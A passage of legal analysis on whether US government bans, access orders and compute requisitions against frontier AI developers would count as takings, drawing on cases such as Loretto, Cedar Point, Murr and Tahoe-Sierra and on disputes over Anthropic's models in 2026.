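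Huntleigh sued for the loss of its contracts, going-concern value and goodwill. The government didn't dispute that these were property. The Federal Circuit still ruled against the company, reasoning that the law regulated the airlines by relieving them of their duty to screen, and that Huntleigh's losses were a side effect. The court thought the owner in *Omnia* had a stronger case, because the government had targeted a particular contract, and that owner had still lost.

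Huntleigh replied that Congress had harmed it directly, not as a side effect of regulating someone else, by making it illegal for any private firm to do the work in its contracts and in effect nationalising its line of work. This objection is serious because Congress acted on the view that a federal agency would screen better than private contractors did, which makes it a little artificial to call the airlines the law's real subject. The government also replaced the contracts instead of assuming them, and so avoided the compensation that the statute offered. In the court's defence, most of the contracts let either side leave on 30 to 90 days' notice, so Huntleigh had never had a right to keep its customers for long.

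*Huntleigh* relied on two other cases in which the claimants lost, and both would worry companies that do business with a frontier developer. One claimant ran a heliport in Washington and lost its business when the government banned other people's helicopters from the area. The other had built a fleet of vehicles to carry spent nuclear fuel to a plant that the president then refused to let operate. A data-centre landlord whose only tenant could no longer run its model would be in much the same position as the heliport.

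### A developer whose model is banned

The example company's newest model is worth $160 billion. If the government bans it, the company's takings claim has an advantage over Omnia's and Huntleigh's because the order is addressed to the company and concerns its own product, with no third party in between.

The government would cite *Mitchell Arms* to argue that the company still has its weights, that they are still secret, and that it has lost only the chance to sell access to them. The company's best reply is that using a thing is part of owning it, and that before the ban it needed no federal permission to sell its model's answers to Americans. Mitchell Arms could not have made the second argument, because it needed federal permission to import.

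The reply is less persuasive for foreign customers. Sales abroad have long been subject to export controls, so a court might treat the foreign share of the model's value, $64 billion in the earlier example, as a collateral interest even though the model had not needed a licence before. The company's property argument is strongest for American sales, but under an order like the June 2026 directive, which bars only foreigners, the government will say the company chose to give those sales up.

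If federal approval becomes a settled condition of releasing a frontier model, future developers' legal position on domestic sales will also be closer to that of Mitchell Arms. A company that trains a model knowing that selling it requires permission will find it harder to argue that owning the weights includes the right to sell the model.

### A customer that loses access

Legion LegalTech, the customer that sued in Washington over the June directive, makes drafting and case-management tools for lawyers and built its platform on Anthropic's models. The directive itself shut out Legion's Canadian developers, and Anthropic's general shutdown cut off everyone else. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) quotes the complaint's description of the harm as "immediate, irreparable, and existential". According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion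 LegalTech sues US* (2026), Legion pleaded a "contractual right and license" to use Fable 5 and argued that the government had exceeded the export-control statutes.

That contractual right would count as property under *Omnia*, but a claim for its value would almost certainly fail under the same case. The government ordered Anthropic to stop performing. It did not use Legion's licence itself, unlike in *Brooks-Scanlon*, where it used the shipbuyer's contract. Legion could point out that the directive singled out foreign nationals, a group that included its own staff, but Omnia lost even though the government had specifically ordered Allegheny not to perform its contract with Omnia.

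Legion would also have had trouble proving its loss. TechSpot noted that Fable 5 had been on the market for only three days, and Legion would have had to separate the harm of losing that one model from what it could still do with older ones.

Legion was therefore right to challenge the directive's legality instead of asking for compensation. No court appears to have ruled on the suit, before or since Commerce withdrew the directive.

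### A developer whose federal sales end

The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk shows the problem from the seller's side. Anthropic's contracts prohibited using its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In February 2026 the Pentagon demanded terms allowing all lawful uses, and Anthropic refused. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarizes the later court opinion, says that Hegseth made the formal determination on March 3 and that the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

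On March 9, Anthropic sued in California and asked the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, to review the designation. *Anthropic Sues Defense Department Over Supply Chain Risk Designation* (Beck, 2026) describes the five counts in the California complaint. They allege that the Pentagon ignored the procedure Congress had set, that the government retaliated against Anthropic for its views, and that it denied the company due process, including when other agencies cancelled their contracts. None alleges a taking. Anthropic's lawyers may have left one out without thinking it hopeless, since they wanted the measures stopped and would have had to seek large-scale compensation in a different court, the Court of Federal Claims.

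The claim would have been weak, though. A company has no property right in a sale that the customer has not agreed to, and the government may generally choose its suppliers. If an agency broke an existing contract, Anthropic's ordinary remedy would be a suit for breach.

Sales to military contractors are a closer question. The 2018 procurement statute behind the designation lets an agency bar a supplier from the agency's contracts and from subcontracts for its work. Unlike the screening law in *Huntleigh*, the designation named the company it hurt, but it did not touch Anthropic's weights, chips or right to sell Claude to everyone else. It stopped contractors from using Claude on Pentagon systems, and the courts in *Omnia* and *Huntleigh* refused compensation for lost customers. The Court of Federal Claims recently applied similar reasoning to a subcontractor. Bloomberg Law's *Border Wall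 Contractor Unable to Challenge Biden-Era Termination* (2026) reports that a steel company sought more than $11 million after the government cancelled work on the border wall. The court dismissed the case because the government had acted on the main contractor and had not directly affected the steel company.

Anthropic has had mixed results with the claims it did bring. In August a California judge ruled that the government had punished the company for protected speech, and barred the government from enforcing measures cutting Anthropic off from federal business, according to CBS News' *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic*. That ruling concerned a parallel designation under a different law from the 2018 statute. On September 25 the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion under the 2018 statute by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of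 War* (2026). The majority found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term it considered essential, not for its views on regulating AI. If that finding stands, it would also help the government against a takings claim, because it makes the dispute look like a buyer rejecting a seller's terms.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The petition was still undecided when Morse (2026) wrote *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* on November 20. Morse expects the court to grant it, because the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

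### Pleading an asset instead of lost revenue

It is a mistake to lead a takings complaint with lost sales, even though companies usually measure the harm from a government order that way. In *Modern Sportsman*, the inventor of the modern bump stock complained that he and his company had lost revenue and that the ban had made their patents useless. The Court of Federal Claims said the lost revenue was not compensable, but it let the patent claim proceed.

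Suppose the example company expected its banned model to bring in $230 billion before a successor replaced it, and to cost $70 billion to run and sell. If the company sued for $230 billion in lost sales, it would not be identifying any property, and it would be claiming $70 billion for costs it never had to pay. It should instead identify the weights as its property, explain which state's law protects them as a trade secret, and specify which of its rights in them the order removed. It can then use the sales forecast as evidence that the weights were worth $160 billion on the day before the ban.

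## Compelled access to computing power and premises

Chips and data centres are plainly property, so a developer that has to share them can avoid most of the dispute over what it owned. The main question is whether the government appropriated them, which would be a physical taking, or only restricted their use, which usually leaves the owner to rely on the three-factor test.

### Cable boxes, raisins and union organisers

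In 1971 Jean Loretto bought a five-storey apartment building in Manhattan and later discovered that a cable television company had run a cable along the roof. The cable was a little under half an inch thick and about 30 feet long, with two silver boxes and some smaller fittings. A 1973 New York law forbade landlords to interfere with such equipment, and a state commission set their normal compensation at a one-time payment of $1. New York's highest court weighed the public benefits of cable television against Loretto's small loss and ruled for the company.

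The Supreme Court reversed that decision by six votes to three in *Loretto v. Teleprompter Manhattan CATV Corp.* (1982). The majority held that "a permanent physical occupation authorized by government is a taking", whatever public interest it serves and however little space it fills. Because a third party's equipment was permanently on the roof, the Court did not need to balance competing interests to find a taking.

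In *Horne*, the Supreme Court held that requiring raisin growers to set aside a percentage of their crop for the federal government was a physical taking, even though a regulation imposed the requirement. The ruling matters for chips because they are also goods, even when installed in a server rack. An order to reserve one chip in five for federal use would closely resemble the raisin reserve, except that the government would eventually return the chips.

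The Supreme Court's *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021) makes that difference less important. A California regulation let union organisers enter farms to talk to workers for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year, with one hour before work, one at lunch and one after work. In October 2015, organisers entered a strawberry nursery without notice at five in the morning and called to hundreds of workers through bullhorns. The nursery and a fruit packer sued. The lower courts ruled against them because the regulation did not allow access at all hours, every day of the year.

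Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for a majority of six, rejected that reasoning. He considered the right to exclude others fundamental to owning anything. The regulation took part of that right from the growers and gave it to the organisers, rather than limiting what the growers could do with their land. Roberts called this an appropriation, so the three-factor test had "no place". The limits on hours and days affected only how much compensation the state owed. He told courts in later cases to ask whether the government had appropriated the property, for its own benefit or a third party's, or had only limited what the owner could do with it, regardless of the measure's legal form.

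Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting with two colleagues, considered the organisers' visits a temporary invasion that the state could permit. In his view, California had regulated the growers' right to exclude but had not appropriated it. The dissent has a point, because any rule about whom a business must admit changes that right to some degree, and Roberts needed several exceptions to keep his holding from covering every such rule. Echeverria, writing in the UC Davis Law Review, doubts that courts apply a literal per se rule to physical takings. The majority described its approach as old as the Republic, but Echeverria calls it a relatively modern invention and points to physical takings claims that the Supreme Court has rejected.

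### Entries that are not takings

Roberts's exceptions include isolated trespasses. If officials enter a data centre once without an order giving them the right to do so, the company may be able to sue for trespass, but the government has not appropriated anything. A developer facing repeated informal visits would therefore want to find out whether anyone has claimed a continuing right to make them.

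Another exception covers limits that property law already contained, because an owner who never had the right to keep someone out loses nothing when that person comes in. Roberts meant traditional privileges to enter private land. *Per Se Non-Takings* adds rights of access to cemeteries and the duties of businesses that serve the public, and it lists law enforcement and investigations among the activities for which courts have refused compensation. A search of a data centre under a warrant would almost certainly fall within this group.

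The remaining exception comes from *PruneYard* (1980). California's highest court had recognised a right to hand out leaflets in a privately owned shopping centre, and the U.S. Supreme Court applied the three-factor test and found no taking. Roberts distinguished that case because the shopping centre was already open to the public, while the nursery was not. A data centre is at least as closed as the nursery's packing shed. But the government could argue that a developer that sells its model's answers to the public has, in a sense, opened its chips to the public, even if its building is closed.

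The treatment of access that an owner grants in return for a permit, including most safety inspections, belongs with the law on permit conditions.

### Officials in the server hall

Suppose the government orders the example company to admit two federal officials to its largest data centre for eight hours every weekday, for 90 days, so that they can watch what the company runs there. The company's takings claim would be stronger than the one in *Cedar Point*, because the union organisers in that case could stay for only three hours a day, outside working time, whereas the officials would be there all day. Showing that the officials caused no disruption would not help the government.

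The company would probably win, but the award would be small. Compensation is the market value of what the government took, which here is the use of a couple of desks and access to the premises for three months. That is closer to the rent on a small office than to the value of a data centre. The company would worry far more about what the officials might learn, and about customers leaving because the government was watching. Lost customers are a collateral interest, so the compensation would not cover them. If the officials copied secret code or model weights, the company would need to bring a separate claim.

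The government's most promising defence is that the officials are conducting an investigation. That would be persuasive if they were looking for evidence of a particular crime, but much less so for a standing presence with no suspected offence. Accepting the defence there would let the government avoid *Cedar Point* for any access order by describing the visitors as investigators.

### Federal equipment in the racks

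An open-ended order to house two cabinets of federal monitoring equipment would be very close to *Loretto*. Under *Cedar Point*, an end date would reduce the compensation owed, but the order would still be a taking. Telephone companies have litigated the same issue over buildings that resemble data centres.

In 1992 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) required local telephone companies to give competitors space in their central offices, the buildings where customers' lines meet the rest of the network. Under "physical co-location", the competitor owned the equipment and had exclusive use of part of the office. In a few situations the FCC instead allowed "virtual co-location", in which the telephone company owned and maintained the equipment but the competitor chose the type.

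In *Bell Atlantic Telephone Companies v. Federal Communications Commission* (1994), the D.C. Circuit struck down the requirement of physical co-location. The court could not award compensation itself, but it reasoned that every order of physical co-location would seem to be a taking under *Loretto*, so the FCC needed clear authority from Congress. The statute let the FCC order "physical connections" between carriers but did not clearly authorize it to hand over floor space. The court feared that agencies could otherwise use vague statutes to expose the Treasury to liability "both massive and unforeseen". It sent virtual co-location back to the FCC without deciding whether that would also be a taking.

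*Bell Atlantic* gives a developer a way to stop an order before federal equipment is installed, which a claim for compensation ordinarily cannot do. An export-control statute, for instance, would be a poor basis for making a company house that equipment. But Judge Randolph, of the court that decided *Bell Atlantic*, argued in a separate opinion in *Building Owners & Managers Ass'n International v. Federal Communications Commission* that the case was wrongly decided and should be overruled. He began from the principle that owners can sue the United States for compensation after a taking.

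Courts elsewhere agreed that forcing a company to house equipment is a taking. In *GTE Northwest* (1995), the Oregon Supreme Court found that similar state rules were a taking because they required a direct attachment to the telephone company's premises, someone else owned the equipment, and the company had no choice. The court considered it irrelevant that the industry was heavily regulated and that the company knew this when it acquired the property. In a case decided by Judge Carnes's court (1999), seven electric utilities challenged a federal law that opened their poles to cable and telecommunications companies. That court also found a taking, but upheld the law because it gave the utilities an adequate way to obtain compensation.

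The government can avoid most of this by drafting the order differently. It could require the company to buy, own and run the monitoring equipment and send in the results. No outsider's property would then be in the building. The order would resemble a building code that makes landlords install smoke detectors, and *Loretto* expressly did not change how courts usually analyze building codes. The company would probably lose a physical takings claim, even though it would give up the same floor space and also have to pay for the equipment. That result is hard to defend as fair, but it follows from a rule that depends on who occupies the property.

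### Remote use of the chips

Suppose the government orders the example company to reserve 100,000 of its 500,000 chips for 90 days. Federal staff use those chips over a network, without entering the premises or installing anything, and the company's own engineers keep the machines running. No court appears to have decided whether such an order is a physical taking.

The closest case involves copper telephone lines. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 required established local telephone companies to lease parts of their networks to competitors. One of those companies, Qwest, was using 14 lines to serve a business customer in Lakewood, Colorado, when a competitor called TCG asked for them in October 1999. A Qwest technician disconnected the lines from Qwest's switch and attached them to TCG's equipment a few feet away. TCG then had exclusive use of the lines for as long as it liked, while Qwest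 had to maintain them. TCG paid $275.10 a month, a rate based on prices set by state regulators. Qwest calculated that this was $208.64 a month less than it would have made by serving the customer itself.

In *Qwest Corp. v. United States* (2001), Judge Lydon of the Court of Federal Claims held that requiring Qwest to lease its lines to TCG was not a physical taking. TCG had not entered Qwest's building to seize the lines, and Qwest still owned and serviced them. Qwest had lost control of them, as any lessor does. Qwest also argued that TCG's electrons invaded the wires whenever somebody made a call. Lydon was not persuaded by this "electron theory" and found no precedent for treating a compulsory lease of such equipment as a physical taking. The decision also relied on the bargain in the 1996 act, which offered companies like Qwest a chance to enter the long-distance market if they opened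 their local networks.

The government could argue that the order regulates a service, mostly by applying the argument about copper wires to chips. The company still owns the machines, its own staff still operate them, and only electrical signals enter. The government could add that the company already sells computing to the public, so the order merely adds a customer, much as older laws governed whom railways had to carry.

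The company argues that a chip's value lies almost entirely in running work, so whoever has exclusive use of it for 90 days has nearly everything the owner had, apart from the right to get it back. This finds some support in a footnote to *Loretto*, where the Supreme Court endorsed a scholar's summary of earlier cases. Under that summary, the one incontestable case for compensation, short of formal expropriation, seemed to be where the government arranges for its agents or the public to "'regularly' use, or 'permanently' occupy, space or a thing" in private hands. The company would count a chip as such a thing and running a program on it as use.

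During the Second World War, the Army took over the Kimball laundry to clean soldiers' clothes. It kept the company's machines, many of its employees, and one of the Kimball brothers as manager, but the government still had to pay for taking the plant. In *International Paper* (1931), the government had ordered a power company to stop supplying water to a paper manufacturer so that the water could generate electricity for war work. The Supreme Court held that this took the manufacturer's water rights. The case is perhaps the best analogy for redirected computing power, because the government got what it wanted by diverting capacity. The analogy is imperfect because federal officials had clearly indicated that they intended to pay.

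Lydon gave two main reasons for setting aside the wartime business cases. First, the government itself had appropriated the property in those cases, whereas Qwest's lines went to a private company. This distinction favours a developer whose chips are running federal work. Second, the Army had taken over a whole business, while 14 lines were a negligible part of Qwest's. This is hard to reconcile with *Loretto*, where a thin cable and a few boxes on one roof were enough for a taking. *Qwest* also predates *Horne* and *Cedar Point*, and it does not bind other judges.

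The biggest obstacle for the company is the language of *Cedar Point*. Roberts wrote repeatedly about a right to "physically invade" the growers' land. He relied on cases about military aircraft flying low over a chicken farm and boats entering a private marina, and in each case a physical object crossed a boundary. A judge who wanted to keep the rule narrow could limit it to such intrusions.

The details of the order would probably decide the case. The company has the better argument if the government reserves identified machines, decides what runs on them and shuts the company out for the full 90 days. Its argument is much weaker if federal jobs get priority on ordinary customer terms. *Loretto* quotes an old case that draws a similar contrast between a telegraph pole, which keeps everyone else out of its spot, and a traveller, who occupies each spot only briefly. If the government gave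 the reserved chips to a rent-paying private contractor, the company would be uncomfortably close to Qwest's position.

### Radio frequencies and model weights

The Pentagon's alleged use of radio frequencies licensed to the company Ligado raises a related problem, because a frequency is not a physical object. In April 2020 the FCC authorised Ligado to offer wireless services on frequencies close to those used by GPS. Another federal agency had opposed this for years because it feared interference. The FCC attached conditions, some of which Ligado could meet only if federal agencies cooperated, and Congress added more in January 2021.

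Ligado sued in October 2023, saying it had never been able to launch. It alleged that the Defense Department was using its frequencies and that several agencies were withholding the cooperation it needed. Cole (2026), in *Fed. Circ. Punts On Ligado's $40B Spectrum Takings Claim*, puts the claim at nearly $40 billion. The government argues, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Circuit Sends Spectrum Property Rights Case Back for More Briefing*, that the airwaves are a public resource and that licensees own no part of them.

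On November 18, 2024, the Court of Federal Claims dismissed the claim that Congress had taken Ligado's licence through the 2021 law, but let the rest of the case proceed. It accepted that Ligado might have no property right against the FCC, which issued the licence, but ruled that the company could have one against other agencies. It also thought military use of the frequencies might be a physical taking.

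On March 9, 2026, the Federal Circuit vacated the two most important parts of that ruling, which held that Ligado had pleaded a property right and that military use might be a physical taking. Judge Taranto (2026), in *Ligado Networks LLC v. United States*, agreed that the trial court could hear the case and, applying *Darby*, that Ligado had adequately alleged authorised acts. The court thought both sides had argued "at too high a level of generality" and sent the case back for new arguments, without deciding that either vacated holding was wrong. Ligado's claims for total loss and its claim under the three-factor test can also continue, provided it shows that it had property to lose.

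Taranto listed several issues for the parties to address. Ligado repeatedly called its licence exclusive, but the FCC's 2020 order never describes the company as the exclusive user. A federal frequency table lists the bands as shared between federal and non-federal users. The Supreme Court wrote in 1940 that nobody was to gain "anything in the nature of a property right" from a licence under the communications statute. It is also unclear whether a right to exclude counts for this purpose if its holder cannot enforce it.

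Most of these difficulties would not apply to a developer. The example company bought its chips and can exclude others from them. It created its model weights itself, and any trade secret in them depends on state law. Neither asset began as a federal licence. A developer would be in Ligado's position only if the asset it claimed was a federal approval, such as permission to release a model.

The physical-takings question is more worrying, at least for weights. Taranto described the category as "land or other physical things", and thought it was harder to decide whether spectrum use belongs there than whether the agencies' acts were authorised. If the government made the example company hand over a copy of its newest model and ran it on federal machines, the company would still have its own copy and could keep selling access. The company could argue that a trade secret is valuable because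 others do not have it, so a forced copy takes away the right to exclude, which the Court in *Cedar Point* treated as fundamental. That argument is respectable, but *Cedar Point* was about people walking onto land, so the company should also plead a claim under the three-factor test.

The Federal Circuit's opinion is nonprecedential, so it doesn't bind later panels. It would still be a mistake to cite the 2024 ruling as authority that government use of an intangible asset can be a physical taking, because that part of the ruling no longer stands.

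### What 90 days would cost

The example company can put a price on the reserved chips fairly easily. There are 2,160 hours in 90 days, so:

100,000 chips × 2,160 hours = 216 million chip-hours

At an illustrative rental price of $2 an hour, that comes to $432 million. Each 50-cent change in the price changes the total by $108 million.

The example company's compensation depends on whether remote use is a physical taking. If it is, the government owes the full $432 million. Under the three-factor test, a claim for that loss would fail if the loss were measured against the whole company, because it is only about a tenth of one percent of the company's $400 billion value.

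The right price is what a willing customer would pay for 100,000 chips, available immediately, for three months. That price could differ a lot from the one in a five-year contract. Under *General Motors*, the company could use the cost of moving its own work off the chips as evidence of what such a customer would have to pay. It could not add the profit it lost because its next model came out late.

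The company should also count the hours reserved rather than the hours used. If federal staff left the chips idle half the time, they would have used only 108 million chip-hours, but the company could not have used the rest, so the bill should still be $432 million.

If the government paid $2 an hour from the start, there would still be a taking, but the company would have nothing left to claim. If an official set the rate at $1.50, the government would pay $324 million and the company could sue for the remaining $108 million. The D.C. Circuit noted in *Bell Atlantic* that the telephone companies could have claimed this kind of shortfall, even though the FCC's scheme let them charge competitors for the space. An official rate does not settle what the market rate is. The $1 fee under New York's law looks low, for example, because the cable company in *Loretto* had routinely paid landlords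 5% of the revenue from their buildings before the law took effect.

Payment can also hurt the company earlier in the case, when the court decides whether there was a taking. In *Qwest*, Lydon treated the monthly rent as one reason the arrangement was an ordinary lease and not a taking. A careful government lawyer would therefore make a compulsory order look as much like a rental agreement as possible. Treating rent as evidence against a taking seems backwards, because payment normally determines what the government still owes and should have little to do with whether the owner had a choice.

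A right to compensation does not help a company that objects to the work rather than the price. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in early 2026 was over what the military could do with Claude, and more money would not have resolved it. If a valid statute lets the government commandeer a company's chips for a public use, and the government pays the full market price, the Takings Clause gives the company no right to refuse.

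## Choosing what the loss is measured against

A developer that only has to stop selling a model must show a large enough loss to prove a taking, unlike one that has to hand over chips. Courts express that loss as the value the ban destroyed divided by the value of the unit of property, which is the whole against which they measure the loss.

No statute defines that whole in advance. If the government permanently banned the example company's newest model, the company would lose $160 billion, and a court could plausibly measure that loss against any of three units.

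| Unit of property | Value before the ban | Share lost |
|---|---|---|
| Newest model | $160 billion | 100% |
| All models | $300 billion | 53% |
| Whole company | $400 billion | 40% |

The total-loss rule could apply if the loss is 100%. At 53% or 40%, the company would have to rely on the three-factor test, and the difference between those two figures would rarely decide a case. The parties will therefore argue mainly about whether one model can count as a unit by itself.

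### The parcel as a whole

New York City refused to let the owner of Grand Central Terminal build an office tower on top of it. The owner argued that this took all of its rights to the air above the station. In *Penn Central*, the Supreme Court instead measured the loss against "the parcel as a whole," which included a working railway station. Otherwise, an owner could define the property as whatever a regulation restricts, and almost any regulation would be a total taking.

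The Court soon applied the same reasoning to goods. Federal law banned the sale of artefacts containing eagle feathers, even those that traders already owned. In *Andrus v. Allard* (1979), the Court found no taking, because the traders had lost only one of their full set of rights in the artefacts. The example company therefore cannot define its property as the right to sell access to its newest model and then claim to have lost all of it.

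In 1987 the Court heard another case about Pennsylvania coal and largely adopted the approach Justice Brandeis had urged in his *Mahon* dissent. A newer state law made mining companies leave 27 million tons in the ground. The Court measured that loss against all the coal in their mines, of which it was less than 2%.

Justice Scalia raised doubts about this approach in a footnote to *Lucas*. He gave the example of a rule that makes an owner leave 90% of a rural tract in its natural state, and admitted that the Court's decisions did not make clear whether the owner has lost all use of the restricted part or most of the use of the whole tract. He did reject as "unsupportable" the extreme view of New York's highest court, which had counted the *Penn Central* owner's other property in the neighbourhood. He suggested that the answer might depend on how state property law had shaped the owner's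 expectations. The Court did not have to settle the matter in *Lucas* because the trial court had found both of the owner's lots worthless.

### Two lots on the St. Croix River

The Murr family's parents bought a riverside lot in Wisconsin in 1960 and built a cabin on it. They bought the lot next door in 1963, but put the first in the name of the family plumbing company so that the two had separate owners. The state later set a minimum area of level land for building, which neither lot met. It exempted existing small lots, but only while neighbouring lots had different owners. After both lots passed to the same four children in 1994 and 1995, the children could no longer sell or build on the second lot separately. They had hoped to sell it to pay for moving the cabin.

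The government's appraiser valued the property at $771,000 as two buildable lots and $698,300 as one, a loss of about 9%. The family's appraiser valued the second lot alone at $40,000 if it could not be built on. By the government's figures, a buildable second lot would have added about $398,000, so the loss measured against that lot alone was roughly 90%.

Justice Kennedy (2017), in *Murr v. Wisconsin*, wrote for a majority of five to three that the two lots were one unit. He asked whether reasonable expectations about ownership would lead an owner to anticipate that the holdings would be treated together or separately. To answer that, a court looks at three things:

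- how the law treats and divides the property, which deserves "substantial weight"
- its physical characteristics, including whether it lies somewhere likely to attract regulation
- its value under the regulation, especially what the restricted part adds to the owner's other holdings

The law had merged the Murrs' lots after a voluntary transfer, and the lots touched along their longest edge. Together they were worth far more than $413,000, the sum of the appraisers' separate values for the cabin lot and the unbuildable lot.

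Kennedy rejected the simpler rule each side proposed. Wisconsin wanted state law to define the property against which a loss is measured, but a state could then combine an owner's scattered plots on paper and hide the total loss of one of them. The family wanted to use lot lines, but owners might redraw those when they expected regulation.

Chief Justice Roberts agreed with the result but dissented from the majority's method. He argued that state-law boundaries should define the property in all but exceptional cases, and that courts should consider neighbouring holdings only later, when deciding whether the regulation took that property. He called the majority's definition "malleable", and this is fair because two careful judges could apply its factors to the same facts and disagree. Three of the five justices in the majority have since left the Court, so a developer has good reason to preserve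 an argument for Roberts's rule.

### From land to barges and patents

Marien's *TakeTok*, a student article about banning foreign apps, reports that the Supreme Court has given little guidance on applying even the three-factor test to intangible assets, and that lower courts have reached conflicting results. The Court has still applied the principle of looking at the whole property beyond land, both in *Andrus* and in a case about an employer's pension liabilities. The *Murr* factors are harder to apply to model weights, which have no lot lines and do not adjoin other property.

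The Federal Circuit's main case on costly equipment concerned oil barges. In 1990 Congress required such vessels to have double hulls and set dates for retiring those without them. Maritrans had bought a fleet in 1987 for about $240 million. According to Judge Hodges of the Court of Federal Claims, the company sued over eight barges and alleged a total taking of each from its retirement date, about 15 years after the law passed. The Federal Circuit ruled against Maritrans in 2003, partly because, according to the shipping news site MarineLink, the company had recovered part of its investment while it could still use the barges.

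A developer could cite *Maritrans* to show that an owner may sue over particular machines without making its whole business part of the claim. The case only weakly supports treating each machine as a separate unit, because the claim failed anyway.

The bump-stock case is a closer analogy for model weights. The U.S. Court of Federal Claims considered the inventor's patents separately from the 85,000 devices his company said it had destroyed, which suggests that intellectual property can be a different unit from the goods made with it. But the court did not discuss *Murr* and was deciding only whether the claim could proceed. The choice of unit may also have made little practical difference, because the company's business was bump stocks and it had shut down before the ban took effect.

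### The best case for each unit

A court could measure the loss against the newest model alone. The company trained that model's weights in a separate run at an identifiable cost, and could sell a copy of them without selling anything else. If the company licenses the model to cloud providers under a separate contract, or needs separate federal approval to release it, the law already treats the model as a distinct thing.

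The ban itself is poor evidence that a model is separate property, because the Supreme Court considers it circular to define the property by the regulation under challenge. The same objection applies to an argument a developer might make, that Commerce recognised Anthropic's two models as separate property when it relaxed the June 2026 directive for one before the other. To show that the models are separate, the company needs licences, contracts or approvals that existed before the order.

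**All the models.** Successive models usually share training code, data and tools, and the company may use one model's answers to train the next. Customers often subscribe to the whole range and switch between models, so some would move to the older models if the newest were banned. If that raised the older models' value by $20 billion, the company's net loss would fall to $140 billion, or 47% of the value of all its models. Measured against the newest model alone, the loss would still be 100%, even though the company had kept some of the business. Kennedy thought this kind of connection between holdings counted in favour of treating them as a single unit.

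The government would argue that the loss should be measured against **the whole company**, since investors bought a share of everything, revenue from one model pays for training the next, and the company assembled its chips and models to work together. This is the weakest of the three arguments. The company could rent out its chips without owning any model, and Kennedy warned against combining holdings that have no special relationship. Measuring the loss this way would also make protection depend on an owner's other wealth. A rival that owned only a similar $160 billion model would lose 100% of its value under the same order that cost the example company 40%.

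A court applying *Murr* would probably measure the loss against all the company's models if the company sells them as a range. The company would have a better chance of having the loss measured against a single model if that model did a specialised job, such as designing drugs, and had its own weights, customers and licence.

The company's own records could decide whether each model counts as a separate asset. If the company reported all model revenue as one figure and told investors that it ran a single platform, it would struggle to argue later that the models were separate. Moving every model into its own subsidiary once controls seemed likely would look like the redrawing of lot lines that worried Kennedy.

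### A planned pause and an open-ended ban

An owner can also try to narrow the unit by time, defining the property as only the months during which a ban applies. Every ban would then cause a total loss.

Landowners around Lake Tahoe tried this argument after a regional agency barred construction on much of the land near the lake while it prepared a development plan, first for two years and then for another eight months. About 450 owners sued, according to Judge Reinhardt of the federal appeals court that first heard the case. In *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council, Inc. v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency*, Justice Stevens (2002) held for a majority of six that the 32-month moratorium was not automatically a taking, because ownership of land extends indefinitely into the future and the land recovers its value when the restriction ends. Stevens also thought that paying for every delay would make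 ordinary government too expensive or "encourage hasty decision-making" (quoted in CP&DR, a planning newsletter). Owners may still bring a claim under the three-factor test, where the length of the delay is one consideration.

An earlier decision can seem to point the other way, but it left open whether the building ban at issue was a taking. A church in Glendale, California, used to run a camp on 21 acres where Los Angeles County temporarily banned building. The California courts held that an owner could not recover for the period before a court finally declared a regulation to be a taking. Chief Justice Rehnquist (1987) disagreed in *First English Evangelical Lutheran Church of Glendale v. County of Los Angeles*, writing that temporary takings that deny an owner all use of land "are not different in kind from permanent takings". The Los Angeles Times' *In L.A. Case, Justices Order Payment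 for New Land Use Curbs* explained that the Court left the state courts to decide whether the county had taken anything, and a California court later held that it had not.

*First English* holds that once a court has found a taking, the government cannot avoid paying compensation by repealing the measure. *Tahoe-Sierra* addresses the prior question of whether a planned pause is a taking at all.

A ban with no end date that the government later withdraws is harder to classify. South Carolina amended its building ban in 1990 to allow special permits, but the Supreme Court still treated Lucas's claim as one for a total loss. In the bump-stock case, the trial court likewise asked whether the government had designed the ban to be permanent. But the Federal Circuit refused to apply the total-loss rule in *Bass Enterprises* (2004), where the government had delayed oil-drilling permits for nearly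 four years. *Bass* binds the Court of Federal Claims, so a developer whose release is delayed by a long federal review should expect the three-factor test.

### Eighteen days of a 12-month life

The June 2026 directive had no end date and was not part of an announced planning process, so in those respects it looks more like an open-ended ban than like the Tahoe moratorium. The government could answer that it relied partly on a power to impose interim controls, and that permission can always be granted under a licence requirement. Even if a court found a taking, *First English* would entitle the developer to compensation only for the 18 days that the directive lasted.

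Eighteen days is about 5% of the 12 months for which the example company would sell its newest model. If the model's $160 billion value accrued evenly, the company would lose $7.9 billion. But a model may earn more when it is new. If this one's earnings started at twice their average rate and declined steadily to zero over the year, the first 18 days would account for nearly 10% of its value, or about $15 billion.

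The early weeks could also be worth less than average, because large customers may take months to test a new model before they adopt it. Others may postpone a purchase until the ban ends. The company would need sales records from its earlier models to show which pattern to expect.

*Tahoe-Sierra* applies less well to AI when the pause is longer. A 12-month pause that began at launch would last for the newest model's whole commercial life, and a 32-month pause would last almost three times that long. The developer could argue that such an order is effectively permanent, even if it has an end date. That argument seems sound, although no court appears to have considered it. The government would reply that the company could still use the weights to build successors.

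The government would have a stronger defence if a ban came late in a model's life. In *Maritrans*, the Federal Circuit took into account the years the company had already used its barges. In *Cienega Gardens* (2007), Congress had temporarily stopped owners of subsidised housing from leaving a federal programme, and the same court called for comparing their lost income with the property's full value or lifetime earnings, rather than with income from the restricted years alone.

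Suppose the government permanently banned the example company's model after six months, and the model's earnings had followed the same steady decline. The model would already have earned three-quarters of its lifetime total, so under the *Maritrans* approach the ban would cost the company only the remaining quarter. But someone who bought the model the day before the ban would have paid only for its future earnings, and would lose all of them.

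### Adding several controls together

The government might first bar foreign customers, then limit the number of American customers, and later forbid certain uses. If each order removed 30% of the newest model's remaining value, that value would fall from $160 billion to $112 billion, then $78 billion and finally $55 billion. Together the three orders would destroy about 66% of the original value, though none would remove more than 30% of the value left when it was issued.

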